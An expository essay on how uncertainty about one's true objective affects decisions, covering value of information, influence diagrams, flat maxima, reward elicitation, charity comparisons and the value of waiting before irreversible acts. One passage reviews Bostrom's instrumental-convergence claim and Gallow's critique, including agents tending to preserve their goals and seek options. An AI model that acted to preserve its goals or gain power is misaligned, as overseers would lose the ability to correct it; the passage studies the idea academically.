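The value drops to zero because of the threshold. At 75% reliability, an argument in favour of the hens raises her credence to 2.9%, just above the 2.6% she needs to change the grant. At 70%, it raises her credence only to 2.3%, so she would buy nets whatever she read.

The reliability at which the value reaches zero is easiest to find with odds. Her starting odds on the hens are 1 to 99, and the threshold odds are 1 to 37. An argument in their favour with reliability r multiplies her odds by r / (1 − r). To pass the threshold, this ratio has to exceed 99/37, or about 2.7, which requires a reliability above about 72.8%.

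If she has to make the grant today, the decision is not sensitive. She should buy nets, and so should someone who is certain that the improvement for each hen is worth a ten-thousandth of a QALY, the average of her two views. But she should pay for moral research if it is reliable enough and cheap enough, while that person would pay nothing for it.

MacAskill and colleagues based the costs on real estimates and invented the credences. The reliability figure is the weak point, because nobody can check whether philosophers' verdicts are correct, and raising the figure from 70% to 75% changes the result from nothing to $299,000. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people look at how often past study changed their views and how much those changes improved their decisions. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that changes of view may reflect overconfidence rather than learning. MacAskill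 and colleagues reply that overconfidence, self-interest and conformity can also stop people from changing their minds when they should. Both points seem right, so a person's record of changed views gives only a rough idea of what more study would be worth.

A source that is worthless by itself may be useful when combined with another. Suppose the leader can consult two philosophers, each 70% reliable, whose errors are independent. There is a 9.4% chance that both will favour the hens, which would raise her credence to about 5.2%, above the threshold. The two consultations together are worth about $922,000, although either alone is worth nothing. If the philosophers rely on the same books, their errors will not be independent and the second opinion will add much less. An agent should therefore estimate the value of the whole investigation it could carry out, even if the first step alone would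 not change its decision.

An agent near its threshold can benefit from much weaker evidence. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie can become a lawyer and help 22 relatives, or work for a charity and save 100 lives in poorer countries. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% confident that they matter equally. On her scale, the legal career has an expected value of 660 and the charity career 595. The charity career would be better if she were more than about 5.7% confident that the benefits matter equally, so she should value any source that is right more than about 53% of the time, because it could change her decision.

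Sophie should be willing to spend at most a little over sixteen of her forty working years studying ethics to get a perfect answer, though a few years might teach her most of what she needs. The sixteen-year figure assumes that she does equal good in every year of her career. If people do most of their good late in their careers, and years of study come off the end, she would give up more good for each year of study than the calculation suggests.

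### Drawing the decision

A large decision may involve dozens of uncertain quantities, too many to estimate carefully. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) presents a test that can rule out some of them using a diagram and no numbers. The diagram has a node for the decision, one for each uncertain quantity and at least one for what the agent values. An arrow from one quantity to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow from a quantity to the decision means the agent knows that quantity when it chooses.

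To test whether learning a quantity X could help, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Check that X is not itself an effect of the decision.
2. Add an arrow from X to the decision, as if the agent could observe X before choosing.
3. Find the value nodes that the decision can affect.
4. Trace every path between X and those value nodes, following arrows forwards or backwards. Count the decision, and everything else the agent observes before making it, as known.

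If every path is blocked, a condition called d-separation, learning X cannot help. A known quantity blocks a path if it is an intermediate step between a cause and an effect, or a common cause of the quantities on either side. A common effect, by contrast, blocks the path unless the agent knows that effect or something it causes, directly or indirectly.

In the forest case, the founder's wishes affect both what is in the diary and which objective is right, and the objective affects the value of felling. The path from the diary through her wishes to the value of felling is open, so reading the diary might help. If the founder is still alive and has told the trustee exactly what she wants, the trustee already knows the common cause. Knowing it blocks the path, so reading the diary would not help.

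The rule for common effects is less obvious. Suppose a lawyer drafted the trust deed, and its wording depends on both the founder's wishes and the lawyer's habits. The trustee can learn nothing about the founder's wishes from the lawyer's habits alone. But if the trustee can also read the deed, it helps to know whether this lawyer wrote "preserve" in every deed or chose the word with care.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. They assume that an applicant's high school affects the quality of their education, and so their grades, while gender has no effect. In the diagram, the school is connected to the prediction's accuracy through education and grades, but gender is connected to it only through the prediction itself, which counts as known. Information about the school may therefore improve the predictions, but information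 about gender cannot.

If every path is blocked, X is worthless whatever the probabilities and values are. An open path means only that X would be valuable for some probabilities and values that fit the diagram, so the analyst still has to do the calculations above. Earlier researchers had established the first result, and Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof of the second. That proof implies that no other test based on the diagram alone can rule out more quantities.

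The test works for one decision at a time. To apply it to a series of choices, the analyst must specify in advance how the agent will make all but one of them. The first step also excludes any information that the decision itself produces. If the trustee cuts down one corner of the forest to see whether the beneficiaries object, their reaction is an effect of the cutting, so the test cannot measure the value of learning it.

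## How often would knowing the true objective change the choice?

The threshold credence, the value of information and the diagram all test one decision at a time. If sensitive decisions are rare, an agent can usually act on its averaged objective without these tests. Nobody seems to have counted sensitive decisions directly, but researchers in several fields have studied how often a change in values changes the best choice, and how much people lose by acting on the wrong values. Both are relevant to what an agent could gain by learning its true objective.

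### Flat maxima and equal weights

Suppose the trustee has a budget to divide between timber production, which serves objective A, and conservation, which serves objective B. Both have diminishing returns, with the value of each equal to the square root of its share of the budget. If the two objectives deserve equal weight, the best split is half each, for a total value of 0.5√0.5 + 0.5√0.5, or about 0.707. A trustee who mistakenly gives A a weight of 0.6 spends 69% on timber and gets 0.693, a loss of 2%. With a weight of 0.7, the trustee spends 84% on timber and loses 7%.

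These losses are small because a smooth curve is level at its highest point. Near that point,

loss ≈ ½ce²

where e is the distance from the best choice and c measures how sharply the curve bends. Halving the error therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter. Decision analysts call this a flat maximum. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, analysed a yes-no task, in which a person reports whether a signal is present, and concluded that such maxima are "inevitably quite flat".

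Psychologists found something similar when they predicted outcomes by adding up weighted scores. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that such sums predict better than clinical intuition even when the weights are equal or otherwise not the best available. One of his models subtracts the number of arguments a couple has from the number of times they have sex, and the result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples (Harford 2026, *The surprising power of simple predictions*). Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proved that under very general conditions equal weights fit the original data almost as accurately as the best-fitting weights. Equal weights are also more robust than weights fitted to one sample.

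Some researchers saw this insensitivity as a problem, because it stopped them from telling good models from bad ones. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that it is useful, since people can choose whichever model is cheapest and easiest to use. By the same reasoning, a trustee who is sure that income and the forest's survival both matter doesn't need to worry about whether to give income a weight of 0.5 or 0.6.

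A trustee who thinks only one of the objectives matters, but doesn't know which, can lose more. If only A matters, spending half the budget on timber achieves 0.707 when 1 was possible, a loss of 29%. Small errors in the weights lose little because the maximum is flat, but an agent unsure which of two very different objectives is right may be making a large error.

### Options that are good on one aim and bad on another

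Equal weights also work less well when the options that score high on one aim score low on the other. Suppose two people rate many options on two aims, measured on a common scale. One weights the aims equally, and the other gives the first aim four times the weight of the second. Their overall ratings agree less closely as the correlation between the aims falls. Correlation ranges from 1, when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, to −1, when one always falls as the other rises.

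| Correlation between the two aims | Correlation between the two people's overall ratings |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.69 |
| −0.9 | 0.36 |

In many prediction problems, the scores tend to rise and fall together. Students with good test results tend to have good grades too, so it matters little how an admissions office weights them. The weights often matter more in a choice between options, because a sensible chooser first discards any option that is worse than another on every aim. Among the options left, doing better on one aim means doing worse on at least one other. A house hunter who starts with a hundred houses will find many that are small, ugly and expensive, but the last three are likely to be a cheap one, a beautiful one and one near the station. Results about prediction can therefore make the final choice look less sensitive to values than it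 is.

### Asking only about the rewards that matter

Computer scientists have measured how much of an objective an agent needs to know to plan well. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied a standard planning model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, and each action in each state has a reward. The user cannot specify these rewards exactly, so the program starts with only an upper and a lower bound for each.

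For any policy, the program looks for the rewards within those bounds that would make the policy fall furthest short of the best one. It then picks the minimax-regret policy, the one whose worst shortfall is smallest. Next it asks the user a yes-or-no question about one reward, such as whether it is at least 5, the midpoint of its bounds. Either answer halves the range for that reward.

The forest example shows why the program can stop early. Suppose the trustee knows only that felling the forest is worth between −8 and 10, while leaving it is worth 0. Felling could be up to 8 worse than leaving, and leaving could be up to 10 worse than felling, so a trustee who has to pick one should fell the forest. The halfway question is whether felling is worth at least 1. If it is, felling is certainly best and the trustee can stop asking questions, although the value of felling could still be anything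 from 1 to 10.

With many rewards, the program also has to decide which one to ask about. Regan and Boutilier multiply the width of each reward's range by how often the agent would collect that reward, either under the current policy or under the rival policy that would outperform it by the most. The program asks about the reward with the largest product. It ignores a reward that neither policy would collect, however uncertain that reward is, because no answer would reduce the worst shortfall.

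They tested this on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. On average, the program found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and could prove that it had an optimal one after fewer than 100. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. A simpler method that always asked about the widest range cut the total width to 15.6%, but its policies improved more slowly. The better method asked nothing about most rewards and up to eight questions about a few.

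In a more realistic problem, a program had to share computing resources between two servers as demand changed. After 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the 900 pairs of states and actions, the regret was almost zero. The program needed so few questions partly because it knew that extra resources never make a server worse off. The simulated users also always answered correctly, unlike real people.

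These experiments show that most of an agent's uncertainty about its rewards may be irrelevant to what it should do, but they don't show that all of it is. The program still had to ask dozens of questions before it could settle on a policy, while an agent certain of the average rewards would have asked none.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, counted how many policies are best for at least one reward function within given bounds. In problems with 16 states, 5 actions and two unknown numbers in the reward function, an average of about 30 of the roughly 150 billion possible policies met this condition. With 64 states and four unknown numbers, the average was about 10,700.

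Many of those policies are close substitutes, however. In the largest problems, an earlier method by Regan and Boutilier needed only about 72 of the 10,700 policies to find a plan whose worst-case regret was within 5% of the lowest achievable. Two policies count as different even if they differ only in what the agent does in a single state it rarely visits. Learning the true rewards would therefore often change some detail of the best policy, but often with little benefit.

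### When values reverse the ranking

Some choices depend much more on values. In *The elephant in the bednet*, Plant, McGuire and Dupret (2022) compared three charities for the Happier Lives Institute, which researches how to increase wellbeing. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) provides bednets, mainly saving lives. StrongMinds treats depression with group therapy, and GiveDirectly gives cash to poor families. They measured benefits in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point rise in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. They estimated that $1,000 produces 77 WELLBYs if given to StrongMinds and 8 if given to GiveDirectly.

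The figure for AMF depends on two philosophical questions, which are how bad death is for the person who dies and where the neutral point lies. The neutral point is the level of life satisfaction at which living is neither good nor bad for someone. According to deprivationism, death is bad because of the wellbeing a person would otherwise have had. Plant and colleagues assume that preventing a death from malaria costs about $3,000 and adds an average of 50 years at a life satisfaction of 4.95. If the neutral point is 0, saving a life is worth 4.95 × 50, or about 247 WELLBYs, which is 83 per $1,000. Less grief and higher incomes bring the total to 90 per $1,000.

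AMF is then better than StrongMinds. But if the neutral point is 5, the extra years have slightly negative value, and AMF's total falls to about 6. On the Epicurean view, death is not bad for the person who dies, so only the grief and income effects count, and AMF's total is also low. On intermediate views, which give less weight to the deaths of infants, StrongMinds is better at every neutral point that Plant and colleagues tried.

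Even under deprivationism, AMF comes out ahead in their figures only if the neutral point is below about 0.7. They report that a survey of 70 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya put the neutral point at 0.56, and that one of 75 people in Britain put it at about 2. Neither survey is large enough to settle whether it is below 0.7.

For a donor who averages over these views, the choice is less sensitive to their credences than the reversal suggests. AMF leads by only 13 WELLBYs per $1,000 on the view that favours it most, while StrongMinds leads by about 70 on the Epicurean view. A donor who considers only those two views should choose AMF only if their credence in the first is above 84%. If that credence is 10%, learning for certain which view is true would be worth only 1.3 WELLBYs per $1,000.

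That conclusion also depends on the factual estimates. The Happier Lives Institute has since revised many of them, including the one for StrongMinds. If StrongMinds produced 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 instead of 77, the threshold would drop from 84% to 40%. It might then be worth a donor's time to think hard about whether Epicurus was right.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, from 2026, compares causes that differ much more. It starts with a donor who has $10 million, gives no weight to animals and cares about people in the far future. If the donor maximises expected value, the model assigns all the money to Sentinel Bio, a fund that works to prevent biological catastrophes. If the donor discounts the most optimistic 2.5% of outcomes, all the money goes to GiveWell, which funds health programmes in poor countries. The two cases differ in attitude to risk, not in what counts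 as a good outcome, but the model treats each attitude as part of a rival worldview and gives each worldview a credence.

A donor with 80% credence in the cautious worldview and 20% in the risk-neutral one still gives everything to Sentinel Bio when averaging across the two. Sentinel Bio scores about 10³¹ on the risk-neutral view, while GiveWell scores about 20,000 on either. By the scores in the walkthrough, Sentinel Bio stays ahead until credence in the risk-neutral view falls below about 4.4%. So the donor thinks there is an 80% chance that knowing the right worldview would change the choice, but a large shift in credences would leave the averaged choice the same.

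Moral weights can matter in a similar way. The first donor counts effects more than 500 years away at a tenth of their full value, but a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ would be enough to put Sentinel Bio ahead of GiveWell. Rethink Priorities confirmed, in reply to a reader of its May 2026 announcement, that any weight above zero can change the recommendation. Its own fund draws on 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight, and combines them by several methods so that no single number determines the result. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* still warns that reasonable changes to uncertain inputs can shift the allocation, and says that a fuller sensitivity analysis is under way.

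We would also expect values to matter in these comparisons, because the analysts chose charities that already looked outstanding by some standard, as the house hunter did with the last three houses. Someone choosing between a well-run bednet charity and a badly run one could decide without working out how bad death is.

### Shared first steps

Different objectives may still require the same first steps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reason to preserve itself and its goals, improve its abilities and acquire resources. If so, an agent could choose its first steps without knowing its true objective.

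Gallow tests this claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. His first objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his aims, but he does not try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad draws the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

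Gallow then imagines an agent whose desires are random. The values of possible outcomes are drawn independently from distributions with the same average. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, so anyone choosing on its behalf without knowing its desires would pick wrongly half the time. With three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being the best.

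Even so, Gallow finds three tendencies. One is that an agent with random desires is slightly more likely to favour acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results usually has a middling expected value, because the good results average out with the bad, while an act with one certain result is more often the best or the worst available.

The other tendencies appear when one choice leads to another. Suppose the agent sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes, the first is the best one time in ten, so the agent should wait on the first day 90% of the time. An agent also tends to keep its present desires, because if it changes them, it may later choose something it does not now want. In Gallow's simplest example, keeping them leaves two outcomes to choose from and changing them leaves one. If the values of all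 three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute a stronger claim, that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

In earlier formal work, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) and Turner and colleagues (2021) defined power as having more options. They typically assumed that an agent could reach the same outcome by different acts and would not care which it used. Gallow lets the agent also care about the act, and argues that preferring to have later choices is not the same as preferring power or survival. For example, if taking a safe option ends the game and surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another choice, an agent with random desires will usually prefer to play the first round.

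Real candidate objectives are rarely random. The forest's beneficiaries and its conservationists would both want to put out a fire, and two moral theories a person finds plausible usually both imply that murder is wrong. Gallow's even odds therefore probably overstate how often real objectives conflict over a single act. The preference for waiting is more general, since it holds whenever later options might turn out better and waiting for them loses little enough.

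### Why nobody can give a percentage

Estimating how often knowing the true objective would change a choice requires a representative sample of decisions. Gallow says he knows a natural way to assign probabilities to desires but not to decisions. Regan and Boutilier generated most of their problems at random, and the charity researchers compared only charities and funds that already looked unusually effective. Even a sample of a thousand real decisions would not settle the question until someone decided whether minor decisions, such as choosing a sandwich, should count as much as major ones, such as choosing a career.

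The evidence therefore doesn't prove that sensitive decisions are a narrow class. It better supports the claim that most of what an agent doesn't know about its objective makes little difference to any particular choice, though a few unknowns can matter a lot. The number of sensitive decisions is also a poor guide to their importance, because some mistakes are harder to reverse than others. A trustee cannot restore an old forest after felling it, whereas a donor who picks the wrong charity this year can switch next year.

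## Why do irreversible actions make the uncertainty matter?

A trustee who leaves the forest standing can still cut it down after learning that objective A is right, so information about the objective is most useful before the trees are cut. This gives the trustee a reason to wait that a colleague who is certain of the averaged objective doesn't have.

Economists first explained this using the example of wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers someone who can develop a wilderness now or later, can never restore it, and may learn more about its value. Preserving the land for now can be the better choice even if developing it would, on average, be better than never developing it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. The effect does not depend on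 risk aversion, so it applies to an agent that only maximises expected value.

### A factory and a price

The best-known illustration comes from a 1994 book by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm can spend $1,600 to build a factory that would make one widget a year forever at no running cost. Widgets sell for $200 this year. Next year the price will change to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%, so $1 a year forever, starting today, is worth $11.

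The average price is $200 in every year, so building now is worth

200 × 11 − 1,600 = $600

If the firm waits a year, it can build only if the price has gone up. The factory would then be worth 300 × 11 = $3,300, or $1,700 more than it cost. The firm has an even chance of making this gain a year from now, which today is worth

0.5 × 1,700 / 1.1 ≈ $773

If the price falls, the firm doesn't build the factory, because it would be worth only $1,100. Waiting is worth $173 more than building now.

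Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, used the same example earlier with every sum halved, and varied it to show what the result depends on. If the firm must build now or never, it should build now. It should also build now if it can wait but the factory costs less than about $1,283 (at the scale used here), because it would lose more from a year without revenue than it could expect to save by avoiding a mistake.

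The firm must also be unable to get its money back. Pindyck's example is a steel plant, which can only make steel. If demand for steel falls, other steel companies will not pay much for the plant. If the firm could instead sell the widget factory for the full $1,600 after the price of widgets fell, building now would be worth $827, and the firm should not wait. Building now is better than waiting at any resale price above $1,480. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1996) found that being able to pull out of an investment later generally makes it more attractive now.

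The effect can be large. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) simulated investments whose costs and benefits change continually. It found that, under reasonable assumptions, delaying investing until the benefits are twice the cost can be best.

### Why only bad news counts

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a general rule for these choices. An investor should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake.

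Delaying the factory by a year loses $200 in revenue but saves about $145, because the firm pays for construction a year later, so the net cost of delay is about $55. If the firm builds now, there is a 0.5 chance that the price will fall and leave it with a factory that cost $1,600 and is worth $1,100. That $500 loss next year is equivalent to about $455 today, so the expected loss is about $227. This is more than the $55 cost of delay, so the firm should wait. The difference is again $173 after rounding.

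The higher price doesn't appear in this calculation. If good news meant a price of $3,000 instead of $300, building now would be worth $14,100 and waiting would be worth $14,273, still a difference of $173. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) explains that once the good news arrives, a firm that waited for it earns the same profits as a firm that built at once, so those profits cancel out of the comparison. Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in the article's 1983 version. In the experiments reported in *Investment under Uncertainty*, the choices of students and professional traders broadly fitted the theory.

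### Two meanings of option value

Economists use "option value" for two different quantities, and an agent that confuses them may wait when it should act. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes the two. The quantity that Arrow, Fisher and Henry introduced, now called quasi-option value, is how much the prospect of learning adds to the agent's payoff from waiting, assuming that it does wait. Dixit and Pindyck's "value of waiting" is how much the agent gains from being able to postpone the choice and learn, compared with having to act now or never. It is zero if acting now is best.

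If the firm waited a year but learned nothing, it would still build the factory, and this plan would be worth 600 / 1.1, or about $545. Learning the price raises the value of waiting to $773, so the quasi-option value is about $227. Dixit and Pindyck's value is $173 because they also subtract the $55 cost of the delay.

Traeger gives an example in which this difference matters. A project costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0, with equal chances, so doing it now is worth 1 on average. Suppose anything postponed for a year is worth 60% as much. Postponing the project is then worth 0.6 if the agent learns nothing in the meantime and 0.9 if it learns the return before deciding. The quasi-option value is 0.3, but the agent should still act now, because 1 is more than 0.9. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. If a postponed project kept 90% of its value instead,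 waiting to learn would be worth 1.35 and the agent should wait.

Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that quasi-option value also differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole, although the value of information sets a bound on it. A firm with no prospect of learning the price would build the factory today and make $600. The prospect of learning is therefore worth $173 to the firm, which is less than the quasi-option value of $227.

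### Waiting a year to fell the forest

The same reasoning applies to the forest once we specify three quantities:

- q is the chance that the trustee will learn the true objective by next year.
- k is the cost of undoing the felling. It is at most 8, because nobody would pay more than 8 to avoid a loss of 8, so k = 8 means that felling is irreversible.
- c is the expected cost of waiting a year. If delay reduces the value of felling from 10 to 9 under A and changes nothing under B, c is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

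Suppose the trustee fells the forest now. If A is right, this is worth 10. If B is right and the trustee finds out, the trustee undoes the felling at a cost of k. If B is right and the trustee does not find out, the loss is 8. The expected value is

Fell now = 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × [qk + (1 − q) × 8] = 1 + 4q − 0.5qk

If the trustee waits and learns the objective, the best choice is worth 5 on average, as it was with the founder's diary. If the trustee waits and learns nothing, felling the forest next year is still worth 1, apart from the cost of waiting. So

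Wait = 5q + (1 − q) × 1 − c = 1 + 4q − c

Subtracting the first value from the second leaves

Wait − Fell now = q × 0.5 × k − c

Waiting is better when q × 0.5 × k is greater than c. This is Bernanke's rule with an unknown objective in place of an unknown price. The chance of discovering that felling would be a mistake is q × 0.5, and k is the loss from that mistake. The gain of 10 under A does not appear in the rule, just as the higher widget price did not. The 0.5 is the trustee's credence that felling is wrong, and the rule holds for any other credence as long as the trustee would still fell the forest after learning nothing.

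A colleague certain of the averaged objective would lose c by waiting and gain nothing, so the decision is sensitive whenever this condition holds.

| Chance of learning (q) | Cost of undoing (k) | Cost of waiting (c) | q × 0.5 × k | Value of felling now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | Fell |
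| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 2.5 | Fell |
| 0.5 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Fell |
| 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Fell |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | Fell |

If felling is irreversible and waiting lowers the payoff by 0.5, the trustee should wait only if the chance of learning is greater than one in eight. If felling can be undone and that chance is one in two, the trustee should wait only if undoing the felling would lower the payoff by more than 2.

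As q approaches zero, the trustee has no reason to wait. As k approaches zero, the trustee can fell the forest now and correct the mistake later, so learning the objective after felling is just as useful as learning it before, which is why felling is worth 5 in the last row. As c approaches zero, even a small chance of learning and a small cost of undoing are enough to justify waiting. This assumes that felling the forest doesn't make the trustee less likely to learn the objective. If it did, the trustee would have another reason to wait.

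Hanemann found that some conclusions about option value change when the choice is not all or nothing. Suppose the trustee can thin the forest now, which is worth 6 under A and −1 under B, and decide about the remaining trees later. If a year's delay takes a tenth off any gain under A, postponing the thinning loses 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on average. Waiting is better only if the average loss it avoids under B, q × 0.5 × 1, is greater than 0.3, so the chance of learning, q, has to be above 60% instead of 12.5%.

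### Irreversibility without learning

If q is zero, the condition for waiting fails however hard the act is to undo. The trustee should then fell the forest, as the colleague would, even though felling is permanent and the trustee is still uncertain. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise says that uncertainty and irreversibility change the usual decision rule only if there is also an opportunity to learn more. *Monetary Policy Actions and the Incentive to Invest* (2004) says that waiting has a positive value only if something relevant to the decision will become clear later.

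The −8 under B already accounts for the forest being gone for good, so adding a penalty for irreversibility would count the same loss twice. If the trustee thinks permanence makes the loss worse than that, the trustee should use a larger loss. With a loss of 12 under B, felling is worth −1 on average, and both the trustee and the colleague would leave the trees alone.

### Moral questions and prices

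The algebra is the same for learning a price and learning an objective, so the argument applies to both. The difficulty is estimating q. The widget price will be public next year whatever the firm does. Some uncertainty about values, such as the undecided diner's, resolves almost as reliably. Environmental economists already apply the argument to values of this kind. They often don't know how much future generations will care about a species or a landscape, but those generations will eventually be able to show it.

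There is no date by which Alice's doubts about what she owes distant strangers will be settled. In a case like hers, suppose each year of delay loses a share d of what an irreversible act would gain if it is right, but does not reduce the harm if it is wrong. If acting now is better on average than never acting, waiting a year can be better than acting now only if q is greater than d. This is because the expected harm is smaller than the expected gain, and waiting avoids at most a share q of the harm while losing a share d of the gain.

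In the forest example d is 0.1, and the trustee needed a q above 0.125. Someone who loses 5% of the benefit with each year of delay needs more than a 5% chance per year of settling the question. That chance is high for a question that philosophers have debated for centuries, although someone who has barely thought about it may learn much faster. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people look at how often study has changed their views, which is one way to estimate the chance roughly.

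Unlike a published price, which is known for certain, a moral argument may also be wrong. An answer from the historian who is right 80% of the time was worth 2.2 to the trustee, compared with 4 for a perfect answer. If felling is irreversible and the trustee has an even chance of hearing from the historian by next year, the trustee should wait only if waiting would lose less than 1.1. With an even chance of a perfect answer, the limit would be 2.

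The agent may not know whether anyone can find the answer to its question. In this case, a year without news is evidence that no one can. Bernanke describes a similar case, in which the suppliers of an energy-importing economy form a cartel that may or may not last. Investors can build energy-intensive machines, which pay best if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which pay best if it survives. Either kind is certain to earn something and idle money earns nothing, yet investors may build neither for a time. Each year that the cartel survives, they become more confident that it is permanent, until they commit to the energy-saving machines.

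Suppose the trustee thinks there is a 50% chance the question about the forest can be answered. If it can, there is a 20% chance each year that the answer will turn up. The chance of learning the answer in the first year is therefore 10%. If felling is irreversible and waiting loses 0.3 a year, the trustee should wait as long as this chance is above 7.5%. It falls to 8.9% after one year without an answer, 7.8% after two and 6.8% after three. The trustee should therefore wait up to three years, then fell the forest if no answer has turned up. Someone who was sure the question could be answered would put the chance at 20% every year and might wait for decades.

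We conclude that the argument applies to values as well as prices, but is weaker for basic moral questions because the chance of learning the answer to one is usually smaller than the chance of learning a price, and harder to estimate.

### Where information is worth most

Some facts are harder to learn than a published price but easier to learn than a moral truth. Nobody observes them directly, but evidence about them accumulates. Gierens and Neumann (2025), in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability*, study an investor who can pay a fixed sum at any time for a project whose profits grow at one of two average rates. The investor doesn't know which rate is true, and random fluctuations partly hide it, but the investor can watch the profits while waiting and revise the probability of each rate.

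The best plan is to invest as soon as current profits reach a threshold, which is lower the more confident the investor is that growth is fast. Gierens and Neumann then calculated how much the investor would gain by knowing the true rate from the start. When profits are very low, this knowledge is worth almost nothing, because the investor would wait whatever the rate. Its value rises as profits grow and peaks a little below the uninformed investor's threshold, where someone who knew growth was fast would already have invested. The value then falls, reaching zero when profits are so high that even someone certain of slow growth would invest.

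Knowing the true growth rate from the start was worth most when the investor gave both possible rates a substantial probability. This resembles the forest case, in which a perfect answer was worth most at the threshold credence. In all of Gierens and Neumann's numerical experiments, this knowledge was worth less than 10% of the cost of the investment.

Faster learning made the investor more willing to wait, because each month of watching revealed more. It also made knowing the rate in advance less valuable, since the investor would soon discover it anyway. Likewise, an adviser is less valuable to the trustee when other information is on its way. An adviser who can reveal the true objective today is worth 4 if no other information will ever arrive, but only 0.5 if the founder's diary is certain to arrive within a year and waiting for it lowers the payoff by 0.5.

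## When is keeping options open a mistake?

The case for waiting depends on the trustee still being able to fell the forest next year. But the only sawmill nearby may close before then, which would make doing nothing as permanent as felling. Suppose the mill has a chance h of closing within the year, felling is irreversible, and waiting has no other disadvantage. If the founder's diary is certain to arrive in time, waiting is worth 5(1 − h), so the trustee should wait unless h is above 80%. If there is only a one-in-ten chance of learning the objective, waiting is worth 1.4(1 − h), and the trustee should fell now if h is above about 29%.

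### When acting keeps the options open

Sometimes keeping options open requires acting. Suppose a rare frog in the forest will die out this year unless the trustee starts breeding it in captivity. The frog's survival is worth 10 under objective B and nothing under A. Breeding it costs 1 this year and another 5 over the years after that, whichever objective is right.

At even credence, the whole programme is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so a colleague certain of the averaged objective would let the frog die. A trustee who will learn the true objective by next year can pay 1 now and continue only if B is right. That plan is worth

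0.5 × (10 − 5) − 1 = 1.5

The trustee should therefore start at once, even though the programme as a whole is not worth its cost on present credences.

This depends on the trustee being able to stop. If the trustee had to spend all 6 now on a building that could never be sold, the programme would be worth −1 with or without the prospect of learning, and the trustee would let the frog die too. It also depends on how urgent the danger is. If the frog has a chance s of surviving the year unaided, waiting is worth 2.5s, because the trustee saves this year's cost and can still start breeding next year if B is right. Waiting is better than starting now when s is above 60%.

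### When both choices close something off

Climate policy combines the two kinds of irreversibility. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and a country can't recover the money it has sunk into cutting them. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies the tension between these. A country that expects to learn more about the damage may want to emit less today, in case the damage turns out to be severe, but it may also want to invest less in pollution control, in case the damage is slight and the equipment is wasted.

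*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on the same dilemma. Cutting emissions quickly may mean scrapping power stations early and needlessly, but cutting them slowly may mean having to cut much faster later and scrap newer power stations then.

The prospect of learning can favour delay. Suppose a town can build a clean power plant for 5 units or go on burning coal, and it thinks the emissions are equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If they are harmful, this year's coal will do 2 units of damage and coal burned in later years will do 10.

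If the town will never learn whether the emissions are harmful, it should build the plant now, because building costs 5 and burning coal costs 6 on average. If it will find out next year, it should wait, because it can burn coal for a year and then build the plant only if the emissions are harmful, which costs 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 on average.

If the town can sell an unwanted plant for the full price, building now is better than waiting because it would cost only 2.5 on average. If this year's coal could do more than 5 units of damage, the town should build now even if it could never resell the plant.

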